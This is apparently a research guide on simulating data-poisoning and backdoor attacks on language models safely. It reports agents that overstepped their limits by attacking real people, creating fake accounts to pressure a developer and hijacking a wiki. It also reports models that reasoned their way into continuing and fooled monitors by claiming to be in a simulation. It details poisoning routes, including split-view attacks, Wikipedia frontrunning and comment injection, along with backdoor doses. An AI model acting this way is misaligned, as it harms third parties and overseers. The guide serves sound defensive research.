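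Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. Testers therefore can't count on a model to notice that the sandbox is open and stop. They can rely on it even less in poisoning tests, where a successful attack makes the agent follow someone else's instructions.

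### Stopping a run

An emergency stop has to work without the agent's cooperation. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber evaluation of Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one, it tried to add malicious code to a stranger's software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the developer who had refused it.

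Anthropic later replayed that run with changes. When researchers added a warning about harm to real people before the attack began, the model went ahead with the attack in 13% of replays, down from 83%. After the attack had started, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this to 5%.

The stop should cut the network connection, freeze the machines and cancel any keys the agent holds, while preserving the logs. Anthropic now uses an automatic monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor should check what the agent does as well as what it writes. Monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the PyPI attack when Anthropic tested them, because they also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

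Agents also need a way to give up. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible. It tried and failed to exit eight times, then attacked a third party's machine, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm in advance that a task is solvable, and to instruct the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet, which may be false.

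If something escapes, the team has to help the people it reached. AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and Infobae reports that GitHub helped remove the traces and inform affected users. A team should know whom to contact at each platform before it starts the simulation.

### Leaks through files and crawlers

Poison can also escape even if no model misbehaves. A researcher may upload a project folder to a public repository without noticing the poisoned files in it, or make a private repository public when the paper comes out. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, a study of altered scientific data, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) warn that AI companies may then collect such files for training and that the files may end up in benchmarks. Deleting the original would not remove these copies, and the developers who have them may have no reason to look for them.

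An agent that can edit public pages could also carry simulated poison into training data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story, mentions that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. That was not a poisoning test, but an agent with simulated poison in its memory could post it on a wiki, where a crawler could collect it.

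A leak can even spoil the team's own later work, because a fresh crawl may include pages from the last experiment and contaminate a model meant to be clean. The team should search new training data for its old canaries and invented names before using it.

### Private files on public platforms

Gyevnár and colleagues tested whether AI agents doing scientific research would use altered datasets. They wanted the agents to search real platforms, so they uploaded the data to GitHub, Hugging Face, the Open Science Framework and Kaggle, but kept it in private repositories. They wrote a program that sent the agents' searches to each platform using the researchers' own access key, so the results included the private datasets along with public ones. The program also changed the setting that marked a dataset as private, so the agents couldn't tell which datasets were private.

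The private repositories were the main protection for outsiders. The researchers ran each trial in a separate container but gave the agents unrestricted internet access, so an agent could in principle have posted a poisoned file elsewhere. They uploaded only one version of each dataset at a time, to stop opposing versions from interfering, and used pseudonyms so that the agents wouldn't trust the data because of who had posted it. These steps protected the experiment more than the public. The researchers write that they took care not to release poisoned data on the public internet. They don't report asking the platforms for permission, labelling the files as test material or removing them afterwards.

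A label in the stored files could have warned anyone who came across them. It might also have warned the agents, but the program already edited the platforms' replies, so it could have removed the label before an agent saw it.

The study gained realism because the agents had to find the poisoned data among many genuine datasets. Some missed it because their search terms were too broad or too narrow. A closed library of 20 files would probably have hidden this problem and made the attack look more reliable than it was. Poisoned findings still reached the final report, undetected and without caveats, in about half the runs.

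The same program could have made the study safer, with few drawbacks, by keeping the altered datasets on a local disk and inserting them into the search results instead of uploading them. The researchers would have lost the platforms' own ranking of the poisoned files, which is essential for studying how an attacker gets a dataset noticed but much less important for studying whether an agent recognises false data after obtaining it.

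Live access is harder to justify for an agent that can write to outside sites. AISI's figure of 9 in 43 is not an estimate of the risk in a poisoning study because, as Anthropic points out, cyber evaluations encourage models to persist and work around obstacles. But the people outside the study who would bear the risk haven't agreed to it and gain nothing directly from a more realistic test. A reasonable compromise is to run the closed version first, then let agents read from a short list of approved sites while blocking uploads, posts and messages.

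The subject also affects how much damage a leak could do. Gyevnár and colleagues altered data on subjects such as police stops and hiring discrimination, where a false dataset could mislead people in a real dispute. An invented subject like Eastmere is safer, but an agent has no earlier knowledge or genuine studies to check the poison against. A team that needs a real subject should limit access more tightly.

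### What to publish

To judge a defence, other researchers need to know the attacker's goal, access and budget, the number of poisoned items, the results for clean controls, and the attempts that failed. They usually don't need the poison itself. Gyevnár and colleagues released their prompts, experiment code and defence, but put the poisoned datasets, the code that produced them and the detailed results behind a password, with access on request.

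Keeping the files behind a password helps prevent accidents, since it keeps out crawlers and agents as well as casual readers. It wouldn't stop a capable attacker, who could do without the files because Gyevnár and colleagues chose techniques that were simple and required few resources. To prevent similar accidents, a paper on indirect prompt injection shouldn't print a working example in its appendix, where any agent that reads the paper could follow it.

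Withholding poisoned models makes it harder for others to check a detector. The TrojAI programme avoided this problem by having researchers send their detectors to NIST, which ran them on test models the researchers never received. A smaller team could ask another laboratory to do this testing. The team can also publish hashes of its poisoned files, so that developers can check for exact copies without seeing the contents.

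### A checklist for reviewers

Before approving the first run, a reviewer can ask the team for:

- a dated record showing that every attempt to reach the internet from inside the environment failed, apart from any approved connection
- a list of the simulated sites, registries and accounts, checked for names that belong to real organisations
- a harmless stand-in for the attacker's goal
- an inventory of the poison and everything made from it, with hashes, locations and deletion dates
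- separate storage for poisoned models, and the names of the people who can open it
- a check of all supposedly clean data and models against the inventory
- a monitor covering every run, and a rehearsed stop that doesn't depend on the agent
- for any use of a live platform, the owner's permission and a reason why a closed copy won't do
- a list of what the team will publish, what it will withhold and whom it will contact after a leak

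## Simulating how poisoned text gets into training data

The Eastmere prankster can publish 300 pages, but they enter the travel company's training data only if a crawler finds them and they pass several rounds of automatic filtering that discard most of the web. *OBELICS* (2023), an open dataset of web pages with text and images, began with 41.2 billion crawled documents. The first rounds of filtering, for language, duplicates and quality, left 1.1 billion, less than 3%. To simulate this stage, a team sends harmless marked pages through the same kind of filtering and counts how many remain.

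### From a web page to a training corpus

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that adds a new crawl about once a month. Its crawler saves each page as the server sends it, so it misses text that appears only after a browser has run the page's code. Site owners can also block crawlers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at eight public addresses reported to serve nonsense or deliberately wrong text to AI crawlers. Common Crawl had stored such text from only three. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one assembled its text in the browser, and one returned only a "too many requests" error.

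An extraction program then strips out menus and layout code to leave plain text, which developers filter. A language filter removed 63.6% of the documents crawled for *OBELICS*. Other filters drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Many developers also add a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles a set of good examples.

Duplicate removal can compare web addresses, whole documents or paragraphs. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, used all three. Its paragraph comparison marked 19.1% of the characters in its web text for removal. Some programs also look for near copies by counting the short runs of words that two documents share.

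Finally, the developer decides how much of each source to use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models whose developers drew a training mix of 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion, favouring pages with higher quality scores. Because such a mix can repeat some documents and omit others, a poisoned page that survives the filters may appear in training several times or not at all.

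### Pages that change at the right moment

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker could already edit the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would gain that access and described two attacks that depend on timing.

Split-view poisoning works on datasets that list the addresses of images instead of storing the images. People who use the list download the images themselves, sometimes years after the maintainer collected the addresses. By then some domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can serve different images from the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. Researchers bought several expired domains for each dataset they studied, returned an error to every request, and counted more than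 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Frontrunning requires control of a page for only a short time. Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but many training sets use the full copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia releases on a fixed schedule. The copying program works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. The bad edit stays in the copy even after a volunteer removes it from the live page. Using records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, although they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep the real figure lower.

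Six of the image datasets now publish a hash of each image, and the researchers added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. The check stops split-view poisoning for anyone who uses it, but it also rejects images that their owners have only resized or saved again. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning problem, but the paper reports no change to the copying schedule. Hashes don't solve the problem for Common Crawl, because nobody has a trusted earlier version of the whole web to compare it with.

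A team can reproduce split-view poisoning by storing two dated versions of each page in its closed copy of the web. The program that builds the list of pages reads the earlier version, and the program that downloads the data gets the later one. For frontrunning, the team can replay an old edit history with a bad edit added, then test whether holding the snapshot back for a day would give volunteer moderators time to catch it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that moderators undo 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

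### Replaying the pipeline offline

To replay the full pipeline, a team needs raw crawl files, which contain the saved pages before any filtering. Common Crawl publishes these files, and Ettinger and colleagues released their data-processing code, so a team without its own pipeline can still run a realistic one. The team adds the planted pages to the raw files, formatted as a real site would have sent them, and then runs each of the pipeline's programs in order.

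Each planted page needs an identifier, which should be in the page's accompanying record and not in its text. After every step, the team notes which identifiers remain and which rule removed each of the others. It also searches the surviving text for the invented brand name, because the extraction program may keep a page about Eastmere but drop the paragraph about tea. Some filters rely partly on a page's address, so the team should check that they don't reject the planted pages just because their domains end in ".test".

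The clean control pages, which describe Eastmere without mentioning tea, go through the same programs. If 20% of the poisoned pages and 20% of the clean ones survive, the filters are probably removing pages because of their language or layout, not because of the poison.

Crawling is the hardest step to replay because the pages a crawler collects depend on links, site owners' rules and the crawler's own limits. The team can look up similar real pages in Common Crawl's public index and use the share it finds to estimate what share of the poisoned pages would be crawled.

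### Counting 5,000 planted documents

If an attacker publishes 5,000 documents, a crawler collects 60% of them, and the filters keep 20% of those, 600 documents end up in the corpus. At the same rates, 36 of the prankster's 300 pages would end up there.

This count assumes that duplicate removal doesn't remove any of the documents. If they are slightly reworded copies of one text, the program may treat them as a single group and keep only one.

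| Step | All documents distinct | All documents in one group |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crawled (60%) | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Kept by the filters (20%) | 600 | 600 |
| Left after duplicate removal | 600 | 1 |

An attacker who wrote 50 different texts and published 100 versions of each would get at most 50 documents into the corpus. The order of the steps also matters. If the pipeline removes duplicates before filtering, the one remaining copy of a text has only a 20% chance of passing, so that text will most likely add no poison.

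Zhang and colleagues found both patterns on real sites. One blogger's crawler trap reused a small pool of pages under many addresses, and Common Crawl's 179 captures of it contained only 55 distinct documents. Another trap generated new text for every address, and its 511 captures contained 495 distinct documents.

An average can also mislead when the documents share a site. If all 5,000 are on one site, and the crawler has a 60% chance of copying that site in full, the attacker gets either 1,000 documents into the corpus or none. The average is still 600, but no single campaign would produce that number. A team should therefore report how many documents, sites and distinct texts it used.

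### Comments on other people's websites

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Victoria Graf and colleagues, replays the data pipeline to simulate how poisoned text posted in public comment sections gets into training data. Comment sections let an attacker place text on thousands of sites without owning any of them. The simulated attacker can post comments automatically and test drafts with public filtering tools, but doesn't know which pages a developer will crawl.

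Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that poison reaches the corpus by multiplying three probabilities, each of which assumes that the poison got through the step before:

P(included) = P(the page accepts it) × P(the extracted text contains it) × P(the page passes the filters)

They scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they posted nothing. Instead, they replaced existing comments in the saved pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words in total, then used the extraction program and filters behind Dolma 3, the pretraining data for Olmo 3. Applied to 100,000 crawled pages, their rates give these counts:

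| Step | Share that survives | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Poison appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The overall rate is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The filters kept 5.5% of the pages with extracted poison and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so they would have removed most of these pages even without the poison. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because each comment was on a different page. A program that compares paragraphs might catch a comment repeated word for word across many sites.

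The first row of the table overstates the attacker's opportunities, because a page with comments doesn't necessarily accept new ones from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. If those pages pass the later steps at the same rates, the overall figure for an attacker without accounts falls to about 0.03%. The simulation also skips moderation, because it replaced comments that had already been published with poison. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that protections against automated posting may not be visible in a saved page.

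In another respect, the 0.13% figure makes the attack look harder than it is, because it includes pages without comments, which an attacker would skip. Counting those pages, the paper calculates that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus, which was enough for a backdoor in some earlier experiments. About 4% of the pages with comments carried the poison into the corpus, so trying roughly 6,300 of them would be enough if every comment were published.

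The 0.13% is also a share of crawled pages rather than a poison rate. The filters discard most clean pages too, so poisoned pages could make up a larger share of the finished corpus. The poisoned text would make up a smaller share of the tokens, because a comment is usually a small part of a page. Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, but Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus, so the comparison doesn't show that comments could outweigh Wikipedia in training.

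The researchers tested the posting step on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments. Automated comments appeared in both the saved page and the extracted text. The same approach ruled out online adverts as a route. The researchers found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in saved pages. They also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser and found no advertiser's words that an extraction program could read.

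In another test, a language model simulated an attacker who learns from failure, revising the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters. The revised comments did not survive significantly more often. This is some evidence that a fixed set of comments gives a fair estimate of survival in this pipeline, though a more skilled attacker might do better.

The kind of poison matters more if a developer has a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. After rewriting, 65.3% of 300 poisoned pages still claimed that one company or product was better than its rival. Of another 300 pages that contained a backdoor trigger, only 6.7% still had it. The prankster's praise for the tea would therefore be more likely to survive than a backdoor that depends on an odd string of letters.

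### The same text in different pipelines

Graf and colleagues used one pipeline and warn that others may give different results. Results varied widely when Zhang and colleagues ran text from Poison Fountain, a service that generates deliberately wrong material for AI crawlers, through three published pipelines. The C4 pipeline kept 50.8% of the text, FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and DCLM's kept 0.1%. The same pipelines kept 15.3%, 8.7% and 0.2% of a sample of unfiltered web pages.

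None of the three removed the text for being wrong. Most of the losses came from a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, which removed genuine technical documentation even more often. Poison Fountain's computer code survived filtering at a higher rate than the text. A pipeline for code kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code, although people who checked a sample of the files found defects in 66.5% of them.

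Page layout can change the survival rate as much as the choice of pipeline. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt one trap's pages and filled them with generated text, 91.9% passed FineWeb's pipeline. Without punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed. A team that plants bare text files instead of realistic web pages could get a survival rate that is far too high or far too low.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their replay with a real outcome. They searched part of the released FineWeb dataset for 36 pages that Common Crawl had captured from one trap, and found one. Their replay kept 3.0% of that trap's archived pages, which predicts that about one of the 36 would survive. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because finding one page in 36 is compatible with true survival rates from below 0.1% to about 15%.

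### Adding poison directly to the corpus

In their backdoor experiments, Hu and colleagues added their poison directly to FineWeb and assumed that it would enter a real corpus at random positions. They did not run the poison through the filters that FineWeb's own pages had already passed.

This method suits studying what poison does to a model, because researchers can set the exact dose and compare several doses. It also realistically simulates an insider who can add files after filtering. But if a model develops a backdoor at a poison rate of 0.1%, that doesn't show that an outsider could reach that rate, and a replay that delivers 600 documents doesn't show that they would change the model.

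A team can then train a model on the documents that survived the replay, repeating each one as often as the developer's sampling would. It should use the extracted text rather than the original pages, because extraction may have removed the sentence that carried the attack. If the amount of poisoned text that survived has no visible effect, the team can try a larger amount in a separate run, but it should report that run as a test of a stronger attacker.

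## Simulating training on poisoned data

In the worked example, 36 of the prankster's 300 pages survive crawling and filtering. To find out whether these pages would make an assistant recommend the tea, the team trains one model on text that includes them and another on text that doesn't. It then gives both models the same post-training and tests them after every stage. Training is the most expensive part of a simulated campaign, so most published experiments use small models or skip some of the steps.

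### Two versions of the training data

The team makes two versions of the same corpus. One contains the 36 poisoned pages at random positions, because an outside attacker can't choose when the model trains on them. The other has 36 of the clean control pages about Eastmere in the same positions. Each control page should be as long as the poisoned page it replaces, so that both models train on the same number of tokens.

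The training settings have to match too. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of how researchers score backdoor defences, recommends comparing each poisoned model with a "never-poisoned twin", trained with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but on the original version of every poisoned example. The audit, which covers image models, found that a popular benchmark used different settings for different attacks. For three of the 16 attacks, the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, never fell during training. Those models started out less accurate, so fine-tuning them to remove the backdoor appeared to improve them. But this kind of defence also raised the accuracy of one such attack's twins, which had no backdoor to remove, by 1.84 percentage points. When Xu and colleagues corrected the setting, the gain became a loss of 0.78 points.

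A twin can also reveal damage from training that would otherwise be blamed on the poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an assistant model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,000 examples, of which 100 were poisoned. Its score on 100 easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%. A copy fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples scored 50%, so the poison can't explain the drop.

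Even when both models use the same seed, their training can differ in more than the poison, because a few different pages early on can change how the weights develop. Xu and colleagues found that pairing models by seed did not narrow the margins of error, so a team needs as many repeat runs as it would without pairing.

### Post-training and the tests after each stage

Both models start from random weights and train on their corpora in the same order. After pretraining, each goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on identical clean examples. The team saves the weights after every stage to see later where a backdoor appeared or weakened.

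At each of these points, the team gives both models prompts with the trigger, prompts without it, near misses and an ordinary capability test. None of the prompts should appear in the poison, or a success might reflect only memorised text. The prompt format may have to change between stages. The team can give the base model the opening of a travel article about Eastmere and see whether the continuation mentions tea. After supervised fine-tuning, the team can ask the model for train times.

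A tester who examined only the base model could mistake a successful attack for a failure. In the largest models that Hu and colleagues poisoned, the success rate over 32 attempts with a natural trigger averaged 30.2% after pretraining, but ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across three training runs. After supervised fine-tuning, the average was 92.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low early figures to the chat format of the tests, which the base models had not yet learned. The rate then barely changed, at 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

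Some backdoors have no visible effect until after post-training. As Souly and colleagues point out, a base model normally continues a harmful request with harmful text, so a trigger that switches off refusals does nothing noticeable until the model has learned to refuse. Researchers who study only pretraining therefore choose a behaviour that a base model wouldn't otherwise show, such as producing gibberish or changing language.

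### Early evidence that poison survives post-training

Until 2024, research on poisoning large language models concentrated on fine-tuning, because repeating pretraining was expensive. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues (not the Zhang and colleagues who studied crawler traps) pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used clean data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

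The researchers tried four attacks. In three, a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no special trigger and taught the model to favour one product over a rival or to believe a false fact. Every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack worked even when 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens, was poisoned.

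A measurable effect means only that the poisoned model differed from the unpoisoned one. To test product preferences, Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to two prewritten answers, one for each product. This attack resembles the Eastmere prank, but the test doesn't measure how often an assistant would mention the product when nobody asked about it.

The failure of the attack on refusals is also hard to interpret. The trigger often made the models incoherent instead of compliant, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour. The models had trained on only about 5% of the text in the full training recipe, and the largest averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version.

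### 250 documents

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so a given poisoning rate always meant the same number of poisoned tokens. Their results therefore couldn't show whether an attacker needs a certain share of the corpus or a certain number of documents. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed share has to write more poisoned text for each new generation of models, while one who needs a fixed number doesn't.

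To separate the two, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which changed the amount of clean data without changing the model. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

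They measured the effect with perplexity, which shows how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. It is low for normal prose and high for gibberish. They compared each model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

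The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the usual corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. For this behaviour, and in this range of model sizes, the number of poisoned documents predicted success better than the poison rate did.

"Near-constant" is a fair description of that result, but the result provides little evidence about other behaviours. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Even for gibberish, the experiment only narrows the minimum to between 100 and 250 documents.

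The main experiment also ended at the base model. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. The backdoor's success rate fell to almost zero. But these examples trained the model against the behaviour the attacker wanted, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to include them. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

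### A backdoor that makes an agent act

Hu and colleagues did test this, with an agent that turns a user's request into a terminal command. The attacker wanted the agent to write a command that would download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data: about 150,000 example conversations, 9,369 comparisons between replies, and 200 terminal tasks with answers that a program could check.

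The natural trigger was a company's name in a file path, and the planted one was a rare string, for example in a chat message or log that the agent would read. For each trigger, the researchers compared poison that demonstrated the behaviour in example conversations with poison that described it in ordinary prose, as though the link between the trigger and the command were an established fact.

The descriptions worked far better. They produced the largest model's success rates of 92.7% and 10.5% over 32 attempts, while the demonstrations produced only 3.2% with the natural trigger and 0.0% with the planted one. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a pattern of replies more easily than something the model has learned as a fact, but they didn't test this explanation directly. A team that planted only demonstrations in its simulation could have wrongly concluded that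 post-training removes almost all the risk.

The table gives the results for the descriptions after the last stage of training. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Parameters | Natural trigger, 32 attempts | Natural trigger, one attempt | Planted trigger, 32 attempts | Planted trigger, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
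| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The largest model wrote the attacker's command in 50.9% of attempts with the natural trigger, so an agent of this size that met the trigger once had about an even chance of writing the command. The rate would have been 7.9% if all prompts were equally vulnerable, which means some prompts must have set off the backdoor on most attempts while others rarely did.

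Success increased with model size for both triggers. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of text and poison, so a larger dose doesn't explain the increase. But results varied widely between runs, especially for the middle size, and three small models can't show whether the trend continues in much larger ones.

The researchers tested each trigger on about 1,000 prompts, using a program to detect the attacker's command. A language model judged a sample of the detected commands and rated 98.5% of those from the natural trigger and 93.7% of those from the planted one as working. The file paths in the main test did not appear in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% on these new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents, so it had learned the general pattern rather than memorised a list of paths.

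Both controls support the conclusion that the poison caused the behaviour. The clean models never wrote the command. Poisoned models given a harmless identifier instead of the planted trigger wrote the command on at most 1.0% of prompts over 32 attempts, compared with 10.5% for the largest model with the trigger.

The smaller models, like the largest, showed no clear loss of ordinary capability. But the experiment had only one clean run at each size, so it couldn't have detected a very small change.

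### The smallest amounts of poison

Hu and colleagues also trained the largest model with less poison, using the planted trigger and a single seed. After the last stage, the success rate over 32 attempts was 0.8% at a poison rate of 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%, compared with 20.0% in the comparable run at 0.1%. On the same tasks without the trigger, neither of the models with less poison wrote the command.

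Cutting the poison to a twentieth probably didn't make the attack more effective. The two rates correspond to about 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, and Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to noise from using one seed. The 1.4% figure shows that a backdoor can survive the whole process at this dose. A developer can't infer from it how often that would happen, because another training run might give a higher rate or zero. At 200 times the dose, three runs ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

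### Counting documents or measuring the poison rate

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, while the headline result from Hu and colleagues needed 0.1% of the corpus. In the run at 0.0005%, the poison consisted of 2,500 documents, so 0.1% of the same corpus would be about 500,000 documents if their average length were the same. That is 2,000 times as many as 250, but the ratio alone doesn't show that poisoning an agent is 2,000 times harder.

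But the two studies used documents of different lengths. At 0.1%, 500,000 documents contained 100 million tokens, or about 200 each, whereas documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680. The smallest doses that had any effect were therefore nearly equal in tokens. The 2,500 documents in the 0.0005% run contained about 500,000 tokens, and the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained 420,000.

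Their effects were very different, though. Almost any string of random characters counts as gibberish, but the agent had to write one particular command correctly. It also had to do so after three stages of clean post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested base models immediately after training them on the poisoned data.

The studies also scored success differently. Souly and colleagues averaged the change in a model's output across their prompts, while Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Hu and colleagues' more generous scoring made the attack on the agent look easier, so it can't explain why that attack needed more poison.

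Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five single-seed runs covering all three model sizes, and none of the finished agents wrote the command. A team therefore can't assume that 250 documents are enough for every attack. The result doesn't contradict the earlier study, because the behaviour was harder to learn and the documents were probably shorter.

The poison rate doesn't reliably predict an attack's success either. In another single run, a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on 50,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens, a rate of 0.025%. The planted trigger worked 20.8% of the time. The three models of that size trained at a rate of 0.1% reached at most 9.4%, although their training data contained roughly ten times as many poisoned documents. Chance could explain much of the gap, as could the larger amount of clean text in the main experiment.

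Fine-tuning experiments support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% in all three. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to make an extra tool call that would send away the user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year. In 161 training runs, no backdoor worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data.

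The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Among successful runs with no more poisoned examples than clean ones, 31 of 36 models showed the behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs enough poisoned examples to teach the model the behaviour and enough clean ones to limit it to prompts with the trigger.

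A campaign report should therefore give the poisoned documents' total length and how often the model read each one, as well as their number and the poison rate. No one can predict from these studies what the 36 Eastmere pages would do. There are fewer of them than the 100 documents that failed to produce gibberish, and they contain far less text than the 100 million poisoned tokens that Zhang and colleagues used to change product preferences. But nothing else in the corpus mentions Eastmere, so there are no honest pages to counteract the prankster's. A null result is more likely, but the team has to train the model to find out.

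### Cheaper experiments and what they miss

Hu and colleagues pretrained each of their largest models for 4.5 days on 16 H200 chips, or about 1,730 GPU-hours. Post-training added about 100 more. The main experiment had 36 poisoned models and three clean ones, which together come to roughly 40,000 GPU-hours, or $120,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens takes more than eight times as much compute as one with 4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

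These are the main ways to spend less:

| Method | Approximate cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain a model with 0.6 billion parameters | 420 GPU-hours, a quarter of the cost at 4 billion | Whether a backdoor that fails here would work in a larger model |
| Resume pretraining from a saved checkpoint | Under 1% of a full run, for a few hundred steps | How poison spread across the whole of pretraining would behave |
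| Fine-tune a finished model on poison | 60 GPU-hours for 4 billion parameters and 140,000 examples | Whether poison from the web would survive pretraining and post-training |
| Put several experiments in one pretraining run | One run, shared between them | What each kind of poison would do without the others |
| Add harmless poison to a developer's own run | Almost nothing beyond the planned run | How the same model would behave without the poison |

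Using a small model is the simplest way to save resources, but it can miss a serious backdoor. In one of the three smallest models that Hu and colleagues trained, the attack with the natural trigger had a final success rate of 0.5%. A team that trained only that model might have abandoned an attack that succeeded on about 93% of prompts at the largest size.

To resume training from a checkpoint, a team needs a model whose developer has published weights saved partway through pretraining, along with the data and the training program's internal state. Souly and colleagues used this method with Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They started from its halfway point and trained for up to 300 steps, compared with 143,000 in the full run. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than the poison rate did, which is some evidence that the method captures how a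 model learns a simple backdoor.

A short training run is less reliable for measuring how long a backdoor lasts. Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned text with clean text in several ways, and the backdoor worked almost every time at first in each case. When they continued training on clean text alone, the success rate fell at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in. A short run concentrates the poison in a few hundred steps, so its backdoor may fade faster or more slowly than one learned over months.

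The learning rate can also distort a shortcut's results. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an attack needed 20 poisoned examples to reach 80% success at their highest learning rate, and 90 at a sixteenth of that rate. A team that fine-tunes at an unrealistically high rate could therefore underestimate several-fold how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

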